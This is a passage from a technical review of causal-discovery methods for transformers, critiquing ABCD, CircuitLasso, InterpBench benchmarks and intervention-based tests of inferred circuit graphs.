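where yᵢ is token i's state on entering the layer. The value vectors are uncorrelated only if these states are at right angles to each other. Two occurrences of the same word would normally have similar states. ABCD also treats the earlier layers as the source of the context that the value vectors carry, and those layers supply context by copying information between tokens, which tends to make their states more alike.

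An analyst could avoid the assumption by computing the covariance from the actual outputs, but their 64 columns provide few samples for a 60-token review, especially for tests that control for many tokens at once.

The third row of the table adds the residual connection, which ABCD leaves out. If the value vectors are the vectors already in the residual stream, adding the head's output to them replaces A with I + A. The partial correlation between tokens 1 and 3 is then no longer zero, and the correlations for the two remaining edges fall by more than half.

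Another difficulty is that softmax weights are always positive, so in a model without a mask every entry of AAᵀ is positive and no two tokens are exactly independent. The same is true with GPT's mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones, because every token still gives some weight to the first. Two tokens are exactly independent after controlling for others only if the weights are in exactly the right proportions, as in the original example. In practice, whether ABCD removes an edge therefore depends on the significance threshold and the number of samples. With 64 samples and a 1 per cent threshold, ABCD treats a plain correlation below about 0.32 as zero.

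In the last row, token 3 gives almost no attention to token 1, so the two test as independent without controlling for anything. The algorithm therefore marks token 2 as a collider, with arrowheads into it from both sides. The arrowhead on the edge between tokens 2 and 3 means that token 2 does not cause token 3, even though it receives 49 per cent of token 3's attention. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones in a GPT model, so the only explanation left for that edge is a latent common cause.

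ABCD reaches this conclusion because the head reads token 2's value vector, which the analogy treats as noise. Token 2 would count as a cause only if token 3 depended on token 2's output, including the part that came from token 1.

### A graph of the tokens is not a graph of the computation

Within one attention layer, the outputs depend on the value vectors but not on each other, so the computation graph has arrows from value vectors to outputs and none between outputs. Overwriting the output at token 2 cannot change the output at token 3, and in the last layer no later attention could pass the change on. Correlations between outputs come from value vectors that they both depend on or from correlations between different value vectors. A chain between outputs, such as 1–2–3, would therefore misdescribe how the model computes.

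ABCD is instead meant to infer a causal graph of the process that produced the sequence. Such a graph has a clear meaning for a viewer's film history, since watching one film may lead someone to watch another, and an unrecorded intention may lead them to watch both. It is less clear what it would mean for one word of a review to cause another. Rohekar and colleagues say that where the graph has no causal meaning, it can still describe which tokens are conditionally independent.

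### Explaining predictions with CLEANN

Rohekar and colleagues tested ABCD through an application called CLEANN, which looks for a small set of tokens that explains a prediction. CLEANN adds the model's prediction to the sequence, learns a graph with ABCD, and finds sets of tokens that the graph connects to the prediction. It then deletes these sets from the input one at a time, starting with the smallest, until the prediction changes.

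The table gives the average size of the explaining set for a BERT classifier of IMDb film reviews, with 25,000 reviews at each length. Pure-Attention chooses tokens by their attention weights in a step-by-step search. Smart-Attention adds a token only if it narrows the gap between the original prediction and the runner-up.

| Method | 20 tokens | 30 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
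| CLEANN | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.58 | 3.53 |
| Smart-Attention | 3.62 | 4.63 | 6.03 | 6.41 |
| Pure-Attention | 5.52 | 8.88 | 12.71 | 13.14 |

In one negative review, CLEANN chose "bad" and "but". Each of the other methods chose "bad" together with an irrelevant word, "pizza" or "cinema".

These results show that CLEANN finds short explanations, but they don't test whether the graph is correct. CLEANN returns a set only after checking that deleting it changes the prediction. The causal evidence comes from these deletions, and CLEANN uses the graph only to choose which sets to try. It also favours small sets by trying them first. An exhaustive search in the same order would find the smallest explanation without a graph, although it would need far more runs of the model. A better test of the graph would allow each method the same number of deletions, or compare CLEANN with a version that uses a random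 graph.

The advantage was smaller for film recommendations. With a recommender trained on the MovieLens dataset, CLEANN's sets were smaller than Pure-Attention's in about 25 per cent of sessions, larger in about 10 per cent, and the same size in the rest.

### Othello and chess

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) adapt ABCD to GPT models that predict moves in Othello and chess. They divide each row of A by its diagonal entry before computing the covariance. This doesn't affect the tests, because rescaling a variable leaves its partial correlations unchanged. They still assume that the value vectors are uncorrelated, based on the central limit theorem.

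They calculate a confidence score from the p-values of the independence tests instead of checking edges. The score is high when the p-values for dependent pairs cluster near zero and those for independent pairs are spread out. The models were trained on real games and tested on 1,000 games of random legal moves. They chose legal moves more often when the score was higher, but the difference in average score between legal and illegal choices was statistically significant only for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. In Othello, removing the heads with the lowest scores also did less damage than removing those with the highest.

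The score therefore gives some information about when the model will make a mistake, but this doesn't establish that the graph is right. Attention might be less focused at positions that are difficult for the model, which would also change the p-values. The rules of Othello determine which earlier moves made a later one possible, so a researcher could check the graph's edges directly over many games. Rohekar and colleagues do this only for illustrative examples. In one, the graph correctly shows that the second move doesn't depend on the first. But the second token always gives the first some attention, so the method can only have found them independent because their correlation was too weak to be statistically significant. With 64 samples and the paper's 1 per cent significance threshold, the first move could receive up to about a quarter of the second's attention and the two would still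 be classed as independent.

### Using gradients and predictions instead

Other methods also use a transformer to find causes in its data but don't take the graph from its attention weights. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, study time series such as traffic or air quality measurements. They train a transformer to predict the next value of each variable, then measure how sensitive each prediction is to each past value. Variable j at lag ℓ is a direct cause of variable i if and only if

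$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}} \log p(x_{i,t} \mid \text{past})\right)^{2}\right] > 0$$

In words, changing the past value must change the predicted distribution when all other past values are held fixed. The theorem assumes faithfulness, no effects within a single time step, and a window long enough to include every direct cause. Any hidden variable must be independent of the non-causes once the direct causes are known. The past values must also be able to vary separately, so none can be an exact copy of another. In practice, Wang and colleagues approximate the sensitivities with a gradient method called layer-wise relevance propagation and keep only the few strongest causes of each variable.

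They also tried to infer the graph from attention, but this recovered little of the true graph in transformers with several layers. With one layer, the result was much more accurate and agreed better with the gradients. As in the 2019 experiments on text classifiers, the attention weights were harder to interpret when information mixed between positions. Gradients track an input's influence through every layer, so they don't require each position to represent a single variable.

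The method still fails when common causes are missing. The table shows its results on simulated linear data with ten recorded variables. Precision is the share of reported edges that are real, recall is the share of real edges that the method finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Hidden variables | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
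| 10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The method found all the real edges, but with ten hidden variables, more than half of the edges it reported were false. A discovery algorithm that allows for latent confounders removed many of these false edges when applied to the transformer's graph.

The theorem covers any model that predicts well enough, although the paper's title suggests that transformers have a special ability to learn causes. In many of the simulations, the transformer was about matched by a convolutional network, an older design that applies the same small filter along the series. On a medical dataset, a two-layer MLP did better than the transformer. Chronos-2, a large model pretrained to forecast many kinds of time series, gave only a rough graph when Wang and colleagues used it without further training.

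*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) uses a model's predictions to test independence in sequences of events, such as the error codes a car records before a fault. It compares the predicted probability of an event with and without an earlier event, while randomizing the events between them so that only a direct effect remains. On simulated sequences with 1,000 types of event, it reached an F1 of 91 per cent, against about 50 per cent for attention weights. Its graphs differed from the true ones by 29 edges on average (the structural Hamming distance), while graphs from attention differed by 321. The attention weights came from a BERT model and SEQ2CAUSE used a LLaMA-style one, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap. A method using gradients from the LLaMA-style model scored 67 per cent, which suggests that the new test accounts for much of the improvement. SEQ2CAUSE assumes causal sufficiency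 and a strong form of the faithfulness condition.

A transformer can also produce the graph as its output. *Arrow* (Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained one on synthetic datasets with known graphs. Given a new table, the model predicts which variables share an edge and their order, which together give a directed graph without cycles. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) instead constructs a transformer whose fixed weights carry out the steps of an existing discovery algorithm. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) starts with a causal graph instead and uses it to adjust the attention of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. This slightly improved predictions on simulated data whose distribution had shifted, while a random graph didn't help.

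All of these methods look for causes in the data that a transformer processes. To study the transformer itself, a researcher could give a table of its activations to a model like Arrow, which accepts any table of observations. But Arrow was trained on data from causal models with noise, so its predictions may be unreliable for a table in which some columns exactly determine others.

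## Fitting a sparse graph without the usual guarantees

In June 2026, Yin and colleagues published CircuitLasso, a method that runs causal discovery on a table of a model's activations. They concede that its assumptions hold only approximately. CircuitLasso predicts each component from the components before it and keeps the predictors that help most, instead of searching for separating sets as the PC algorithm does.

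### One regression per component

Let X be the table of activations, with one row per component and one column per prompt. CircuitLasso looks for the matrix of edge weights A that minimises

$$\lVert X - A^{\top}X \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \text{ unless } i \text{ comes before } j$$

The first term is the total squared error when every component is predicted from the others. The second is the Lasso penalty on the sizes of the weights. The condition on the right is a mask based on the order of computation. In a two-layer model the order is attention 1, MLP 1, attention 2, MLP 2, so MLP 1 can depend only on attention 1, and MLP 2 can depend on the other three. The mask determines the direction of every edge and rules out cycles.

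Once the order is fixed, the graph can be fitted with a separate regression for each component. Shojaie and Michailidis (2009), in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, derived this for any set of variables with a natural order. They also proved that the regressions recover the true graph as the data grow, but the proof requires stringent conditions when the ordinary Lasso penalty is used. The proof also assumes independent noise and no missing common causes, so Yin and colleagues don't rely on such guarantees.

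For SAE features, the regression predicts each feature in one layer from the features in the layer before. Each target feature has 32,768 possible predictors but only 8,551 sentences of data, so a regression without a penalty could usually fit every target perfectly in infinitely many ways. The choice of graph therefore depends heavily on the penalty.

Yin and colleagues interpret the residuals as linearization error and say they also absorb whatever the omitted components contribute, which is only partly true. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the predictors, so any part of an omitted contribution that correlates with the predictors goes into the edge weights instead.

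### Why sorting by variance is not the problem

Several well-known methods use a similar regression but have to learn the order of the variables from the data. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that these methods succeeded on simulated data largely because of an accident of the simulations. In the chain X → Z → Y from the first numerical example, each variable adds noise to the one before, so the variances are 1, 2 and 3, and sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order.

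In the simulations that Reisach and colleagues examined, more than 94 per cent of directed paths on average ran from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. In a real dataset on protein signalling, 57 per cent did, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. On the simulated data, a baseline that sorts the variables by variance and then runs a Lasso regression of each on its predecessors did about as well as the leading methods. Those methods did much worse when every variable was rescaled to the same variance.

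Yin and colleagues answer that this criticism doesn't apply to them because the order comes from the architecture. They are right about the direction of the edges. But CircuitLasso is then the second step of that baseline, using layer order instead of variance order, and a correct order gives no evidence about which of the permitted edges are real.

Scale can still affect which edges survive. Reisach and colleagues point out that the Lasso penalty works well only if the variables have comparable scales. Yin and colleagues standardise the predictors before fitting, but the target's scale matters too. With one standardised predictor, the fitted weight is the correlation times the target's standard deviation, minus the penalty. If two targets each have a correlation of 0.3 with the predictor but have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a penalty of 0.5 deletes the first edge and gives the second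 a weight of 2.5. Unless the targets are also standardised, components with larger activations will get more incoming edges.

### Whether a real edge must have a nonzero weight

Yin and colleagues defend the linear model by saying that a real dependency "generically" has a nonzero regression coefficient. In other words, if one component affects another, their partial correlation given every other earlier component is nonzero. This is a form of the faithfulness condition, applied to one conditioning set per edge instead of every possible set.

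*Variable selection in high-dimensional linear models* (Bühlmann, Kalisch and Maathuis, 2009) introduces a stronger version called *partial faithfulness*, which means that a predictor with a nonzero coefficient stays correlated with the target whichever other predictors an analyst controls for. The paper proves that this holds with probability one in a linear model if no predictor is an exact linear function of the others, the error is uncorrelated with every predictor, and the nonzero coefficients come from a continuous distribution.

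A transformer can break each of these conditions. The residual stream after a layer is exactly the stream before the layer plus the layer's outputs, so a table that contains all of them has no unique set of coefficients. Trained weights need not behave like random draws. Omitted components can make the error correlate with the predictors.

Because CircuitLasso controls for all earlier components at once, it can find an edge that PC would miss because of cancelling paths, provided the cancelling component is in the data. Nonlinear relations are a bigger problem. Suppose a head copies a value v only when a gate g equals 1, so its output is gv. If v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and g is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the regression gives v a weight of 0.5 and g a weight of zero, even though g determines whether the head copies anything. If v has a nonzero average, g's weight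 equals that average. The word "generically" is then technically correct, but the weight is a poor measure of how much the gate matters.

Yin and colleagues also built a nonlinear version, which uses kernels or small neural networks and could detect such a gate. They report that it recovers essentially the same skeleton as the linear version. This is evidence that assuming linearity did little harm in their tests. But both versions use the same recorded components, so their agreement is no evidence about whether there is confounding.

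An omitted component can produce false edges from variables that have nothing in common with the target. Bühlmann and colleagues give this example, in which every ε is independent with variance 1:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_3 = \varepsilon_3, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + X_3 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad Y = X_3 + \varepsilon$$

If X₃ is missing from the data, a regression of Y on X₁ and X₂ gives them weights of −0.5 and 0.5, respectively. Neither affects Y, and X₁ isn't even correlated with it. X₂ gets a weight because it shares a source with Y, as in the earlier example of two components that read the same signal. X₁ gets a negative weight because subtracting it removes some of the variation in X₂ that is irrelevant to Y.

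### How the penalty can create a false edge

Yin and colleagues call their graph a conservative map because the penalty filters out weak dependencies. But a Lasso penalty can also add edges that an ordinary regression would not have. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent features with variance 1 that both affect a later component Y. Another component W reads the same two features and has no effect on Y:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad W = 0.6X_1 + 0.6X_2 + \varepsilon_W$$

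W also has variance 1, and the noise terms are independent. The data include every common cause and there is no cancellation, so causal sufficiency and faithfulness both hold. The table gives the Lasso weights with unlimited data, where τ is again the penalty strength.

| Penalty τ | Each real edge, X₁ → Y and X₂ → Y | False edge, W → Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
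| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |

W combines both signals in one variable, so putting weight on W incurs a smaller penalty than putting weight on X₁ and X₂ separately. At the strongest penalty in the table, only the false edge is left. CircuitLasso uses the ordinary Lasso penalty, but Shojaie and Michailidis recommend a two-stage version, the adaptive Lasso, which penalises an edge more heavily if its weight was small in a first fit. If the first fit uses τ = 0.1, the second fit removes the edge from W.

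### Tests on models with known circuits

The main test of CircuitLasso's accuracy uses *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. An existing tool, Tracr, can compile a short program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new models to contain the compiled circuits.

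1. When an experimenter replaces a component of the circuit with its value on another input, the new model's output should change as the compiled model's does.
2. When an experimenter replaces a component outside the circuit, the output should not change.
3. Without any replacement, the output should be correct.

They added the second goal to an earlier training method. Without this goal, components outside the circuit affected the output. On held-out inputs, the main models reached 100 per cent on the first two goals.

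Yin and colleagues ran CircuitLasso on 16 of these models and on a seventeenth that completes sentences like the one about John buying flowers. They compared it with two versions of attribution patching that score edges. EAP uses a single gradient, and EAP-ig averages gradients at several points between two inputs. They measured error by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of wrong edges.

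The first two rows of the table cover all 17 tasks. The rest come from adding up the paper's results for the 16 synthetic cases. They also include a comparison with a graph that has no edges, which is not in the paper.

| | CircuitLasso | EAP-ig | EAP | Empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean SHD, 17 tasks | 3.16 | 2.98 | 3.61 | |
| Mean runtime, 17 tasks | 16.3 s | 49.1 s | 33.7 s | |
| Mean SHD, 16 cases | 2.35 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 3.31 |
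| Real edges missed per case | 1.90 | 1.65 | 2.23 | 3.31 |
| False edges per case | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Share of real edges found | 43% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Share of reported edges that are real | 76% | 75% | 56% | |
| Cases better than, equal to and worse than the empty graph | 11, 2, 3 | 13, 1, 2 | 9, 3, 4 | |

The 16 circuits have 53 edges in total, or 3.3 each. An SHD of 2.35 sounds small, but it is only 29 per cent better than reporting nothing. EAP-ig is 34 per cent better than the empty graph, and EAP only 7 per cent. (The paper's own recall figures are slightly lower, at 40, 49 and 30 per cent, because they give a two-edge circuit as much weight as an eight-edge one.)

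No method recovered any of the 16 circuits completely in any trial. In the nine circuits with just two edges, EAP-ig always found one of the two, while CircuitLasso found one in seven circuits and none in the other two. This regularity may mean that the methods always miss the same kind of edge, such as one that starts at the input or ends at the output.

Yin and colleagues describe their result as "efficiency at parity of accuracy", by which they mean comparable accuracy, not statistical equivalence. CircuitLasso tied with EAP-ig on 12 of the 16 synthetic cases and did worse on the other four, by at most one edge. The 17-task averages imply that CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made about 16 errors on the sentence task, while EAP, the weakest method on the other tasks, made about 12.

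CircuitLasso had a low rate of false edges, all of them in two of the 16 cases, but false edges are unusually easy to avoid in these models. According to Gupta and colleagues, the second training goal makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs, so a regression can't find correlations with them. In an ordinary language model, components that are irrelevant to a task still vary with the prompt.

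The choice of baselines also matters. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, which tests edges by direct intervention, did about as well as EAP-ig, and that plain EAP did poorly, possibly because gradients in these models are very small. CircuitLasso's advantage over EAP may therefore be smaller elsewhere. Yin and colleagues also left out RelP, a newer gradient method, because they considered it as slow as EAP-ig. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), RelP needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and gave better circuits in almost all the comparisons.

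Even a circuit that researchers trained into a model is an imperfect ground truth. Gupta and colleagues found that setting some components outside these circuits to zero affected the output, which they say may mean the circuits are "not entirely true". Circuits found by hand are even less certain. Miller and colleagues found that no two of the seven studies they surveyed used the same ablation procedure, and the choice of procedure can change how well a circuit scores. In GPT-2 Small, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the accepted circuit for the John and Mary task had larger effects than some inside it.

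### The graph of SAE features

CircuitLasso is meant for SAE features, where no true graph is available for comparison. Yin and colleagues used sentences from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical examples from linguistics publications. They fitted each layer's features in GPT-2 Small to those of the layer before. They also used the last layer's features to predict whether linguists had marked each sentence as acceptable. The edges from those features to the acceptability label describe a classifier that the researchers fitted, since GPT-2 itself only predicts the next token.

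The classifier learned little that carried over to new sentences. At the chosen penalty, it was right on 95.7 per cent of training sentences but only 72.8 per cent of test sentences. With a penalty strong enough to remove almost all the weights, it was still right on 69.1 per cent of test sentences. The chosen version was also not very sparse. About 14 per cent of its weights, or roughly 4,600 features for 8,551 sentences, were larger than 0.41.

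Yin and colleagues then traced features backwards through the layers. They labelled each feature by the words that activated it and checked some labels by changing a word. For example, replacing "himself" with "him" in "He said that himself was hungry" reduced the activation of a layer-12 feature for "-self" from 1.35 to 0. The resulting graph contains a path for "-self", as well as features that appear to merge or narrow their parents' concepts. One layer-11 feature responds only to "himself", although its parent also responds to other "-self" words.

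They chose these paths because they were easy to interpret, so the figure can't show how many of the graph's edges make sense. It starts from four final-layer features, only one of which is among the five with the largest weights. Ranking by weight is also questionable, because a weight depends on its feature's units. If a feature's values were ten times smaller, a weight ten times larger would give the same predictions. The top-ranked feature, "-self", has a weight of 12.3, but the feature's average value over a sentence is usually below 0.2, even when the sentence contains a "-self" word. For single prompts, Yin and colleagues multiply the weight by the feature's activation, which avoids this problem.

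Yin and colleagues call the edge from hunger to "-self" spurious and attribute it to the two concepts occurring together. Word order could also have shown that the edge was spurious. In "He said that himself was hungry", the "-self" feature is active only at "himself", which comes before "hungry", and GPT-2 can't pass information from a later word to an earlier one, so "hungry" can't have affected the feature. But averaging over each sentence discards the order of the tokens, and the mask enforces only the order of the layers.

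Yin and colleagues interpret another edge, from hunger in layer 9 to eating in layer 10, as causal because people eat when they are hungry, and they call an edge from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9 "anti-causal". But the graph is supposed to describe GPT-2's computation, and a network could easily use a word about eating to activate a feature for hunger. Hunger and eating also often occur in the same sentence, so the edge from hunger to eating could be just as spurious as the one to "-self".

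To check their graph, Yin and colleagues ablated features in GPT-2 and found that the circuit's explanatory fidelity was similar to that of SHIFT, an intervention-based method. They also removed individual edges, but only by setting weights to zero in their own linear model. This shows which edges the linear model relies on, but not whether GPT-2 has them.

A second application is more successful but provides no evidence about edges between features. The task was to predict people's professions from short biographies, using training data in which profession and gender were strongly linked. CircuitLasso ranked the features at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and the researchers removed 59 that they associated with gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 70.8 to 81.5 per cent, and to 96.9 per cent after they retrained the classifier. SHIFT reached 96.0 per cent after retraining but took about eight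 times as long, not counting the time people spent interpreting features. With only one layer, the method is an ordinary sparse classifier, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this application doesn't test multi-layer circuits.

Researchers disagree about whether such large graphs are needed. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect explanatory fidelity on a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, so circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE features. Two hundred nodes have at most 19,900 connections between them, which is few enough to test by intervention.

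### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists have also asked whether their methods would work on a machine whose wiring they knew. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and studied the chip as it started three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Like a transformer, the simulated chip is deterministic, and an experimenter can record or change any part of it.

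The closest parallel to CircuitLasso is their use of Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal better than that signal's own past does alone. They averaged transistor activity over five regions of the chip and inferred a graph for each game. Telling the correct edges from the mistakes required knowing the chip's design. Some edges were correct, such as those from the registers, which hold the numbers in use, to the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But the graph for Donkey Kong connected two independent parts of the instruction decoder, and the graph for Pitfall missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

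Interventions could mislead too. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that any game might need, but a researcher might wrongly conclude from the result that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors also responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen even though they had no direct role in setting it.

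Jonas and Kording wanted an account of how registers, adders and memory work together, and even a perfect wiring diagram didn't give them one. They advised testing a method on an engineered system with a known design before trusting it on a brain. InterpBench does this for transformers, though its models are far simpler than the ones researchers want to understand.

### Controls for an inferred graph

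Shuffling the data shows how many edges arise by chance. To test the edges between layers 11 and 12, a researcher can randomly reassign the layer-11 rows to different sentences. This keeps the correlations within each layer and destroys those between layers, so any edge the method still finds between them is false. This control is especially important when features are rare. Suppose every feature is active in ten of the 8,551 sentences. Among 32,768 unrelated features, about two would share two of those ten sentences with a given target by chance, giving each a correlation of 0.2 with the target.

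Shuffling would not flag the edge from hunger to "-self" as spurious if the two concepts occur together in the data. A better control is to take layer 11 from one network and layer 12 from another, trained separately from a different random start, and run both networks on the same sentences. The two networks never interact, so every edge between them must come from the shared sentences. If the method finds edges between the networks as strong as those within a single network, an edge's strength isn't evidence that one layer's features affect the next.

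Fitting a graph to an untrained network can test whether the edges found in a trained model depend on training. The residual stream of a network with random weights still carries information about each token from layer to layer, so a regression on the activations will find many strong edges. Some may describe real effects in that network, but training can't have produced them. If the trained model's graph looks much the same, it mostly reflects the architecture and the text. For SAE features, the researcher would have to train new SAEs on the random network, and their features wouldn't match the trained model's one to one. The comparison would therefore have to use overall properties, such as the number of edges and how well they predict the next layer.

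Tests on known circuits also need simple baselines, such as the empty graph. Another baseline draws an edge wherever the plain correlation between two components exceeds a cut-off, and uses layer order to set the edge's direction. If CircuitLasso did no better than the correlation baseline, controlling for other components would have added nothing. The test models should also contain components that vary with the input but don't affect the output. A regression could connect these to the circuit by mistake, a risk that the training behind InterpBench largely removes.

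## Checking the graph by intervention

Controls such as shuffled data can cast doubt on an inferred edge. A researcher can test whether the edge is real by overwriting the first component's value, rerunning the model on the same prompt and checking whether the second component changes.

### What setting a variable replaces

Overwriting an activation cuts it off from everything that normally determines it. In the earlier example of two components that read the same signal, H₁ = u + e₁ and H₂ = u + e₂, a regression gave the false edge H₁ → H₂ a weight of 0.5. If a researcher adds 1 to H₁ and reruns the model, u stays the same, so H₂ does too. The researcher doesn't need to record u or even know it exists.

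A hidden cause can also conceal a real effect. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, give an example in which a hidden variable U affects both V₁ and V₂, and V₁ affects V₂:

$$V_1 = aU + \varepsilon_1, \qquad V_2 = bU + cV_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

U and V₁ have variance 1, so the covariance of V₁ and V₂ is ab + c. If a = 0.8, b = 1 and c = −0.8, then V₁ and V₂ are independent in the data, but raising V₁ by 1 lowers V₂ by 0.8.

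Interventions can also resolve ambiguities caused by determinism. When A copied X and B copied A, no amount of observational data could show whether B copied A or X. An experimenter can test this by setting A to 1 while X is 0. If B becomes 1, it copies A, and if it stays at 0, it copies X.

These experiments are unusually clean in a language model because researchers can run the same prompt with and without an edit, and any difference larger than rounding error comes from the edit. A clinical trial has to compare groups of people, since the same patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

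| Problem in recorded activations | What an intervention changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing common causes | They can't create an effect, because the edit doesn't depend on them | An unrecorded component between two others can make an indirect effect look direct |
| Activations fixed by the prompt | The edited value can vary while the prompt stays the same | The model may never produce that combination of values itself |
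| Cancelling pathways | Freezing one pathway reveals the other | Editing one component on its own can still have no effect |

Layer order already gives the direction of each edge, and an edit can't change anything computed before it. But the graph still depends on the choice of prompts and variables. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to just one word. Deleting these features lowered the model's score for their word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. The effects differed more between SAE families than between model sizes, so an edge found with one SAE may not appear with another.

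Interventions require two further assumptions. The first is that the edit changes only its target variable. If two SAE features have directions with an inner product of 0.3, removing one unit of the first also lowers the projection onto the second by 0.3. The second assumption is that the model responds to an edited activation as it would to a natural one.

Even a successful edit supports only a limited claim. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, editing a layer makes a model refuse a request. This shows that editing the layer can change refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards).

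### Discovery from interventions alone

Most discovery methods use interventions only to find the direction of edges that independence tests have already detected. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) uses interventions to find the edges as well. It addresses systems such as cells, where compensating pathways keep one gene's activity steady when another's changes.

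Their method replaces the faithfulness condition with a weaker assumption, *intervention-immediacy faithfulness*. If the edge from A to B is the only path between them, changing A must change B. This must also hold while the experimenter fixes any other variables. Nothing needs to change where several paths could cancel. Consider this system:

$$B = A + \varepsilon_B, \qquad C = A - B + \varepsilon_C$$

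A affects C directly and through B, and the two effects cancel exactly. The method finds the graph as follows.

1. Intervene on each variable alone. Changing A changes B, and changing B changes C, but changing A has no effect on C.
2. Draw an edge from each variable to everything it affects, directly or through a chain. Since A affects B and B affects C, this includes A → C.
3. Test each edge again while fixing the other possible parents of its endpoint. With B fixed, changing A does change C, so A → C stays. If C depended only on B, this step would delete the edge.

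Step 3 requires joint interventions because intervening on one variable at a time may not distinguish A → B → C from the same graph with an extra edge A → C. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs*, Chevalley, Mehrjou and Schwab (2025) prove results for single-variable interventions, allowing for latent confounding. But their results assume a form of interventional faithfulness, and Mazaheri and colleagues point out that such assumptions fail when effects along different paths cancel.

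The number of interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. In simulations with ten variables and about 25 edges, the new method's graphs had about four wrong edges when interventions were strong and could fix any number of variables. In a separate test with cancelling paths, methods that relied on independence tests made about 15 to 19 errors. When interventions shifted a variable by only one standard deviation of the noise, the new method had no clear advantage.

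The method seems to suit transformers, since a researcher can hold any combination of components fixed. It would detect even a completely dormant backup, because removing the main component makes the backup respond. But layer order already gives a list of possible parents, so steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary. Step 3 then amounts to measuring direct effects with other components frozen, which interpretability researchers already do. It is feasible to test all of the about 11,300 pairs of heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small in which one comes before the other, but not every pair of SAE features.

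The assumption can also fail in a transformer. The head described earlier copies a value v only when its gate g is open. If the experimenter fixes g at 0, changing v has no effect and the method deletes a real edge. Freezing g at its original value on each prompt avoids this, provided the gate is open on some prompts. It also keeps the model closer to its normal state than setting a hundred components to arbitrary constants.

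The method also assumes causal sufficiency, and Mazaheri and colleagues say it doesn't cover cancellation due to latent confounders. In a transformer, an unrecorded intermediate component is the more serious problem. If B were missing from the example, nobody could freeze it, and C would never respond to A. Using every head and MLP as a node prevents this, but using only SAE features doesn't, because part of an effect can pass through the reconstruction error.

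### Why observational scores don't predict an edit's effect

There are too many features to test every pair, so researchers usually decide which edits to try by ranking features on an observational score, such as correlation with the model's answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, published in October 2026, proves that such scores generally can't determine what an edit will do.

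Let H be the activations at one layer and F(H) the log-probability of a given answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations. For a small edit, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\right]$$

An observational score depends only on the activations and outputs from natural prompts. The proof constructs a second function that gives the same outputs on those prompts but responds differently to the edit.

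1. Take the differences between all pairs of observed activations. These differences span a space V.
2. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to V and an observed activation x₁, and define a new function F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁).
3. For any observed x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero. F and F_ζ therefore agree on all the data and give every feature the same score.
4. The edit's effect under F_ζ differs from its effect under F by ζᵀū, where ū is the average edit. If ū lies even partly outside V, some choice of ζ produces any effect at all, positive or negative.

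For example, suppose two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1 and 3, respectively. The output could be the first coordinate, or the first coordinate plus 100 times the second. Adding 0.1 to the second coordinate would change the output by 0 in the first case and by 10 in the second.

The same argument applies to edges between features if F is the value of a later feature instead of an answer's log-probability. CircuitLasso's edge weights are also observational scores, so they can't determine the effect of an edit that leaves V.

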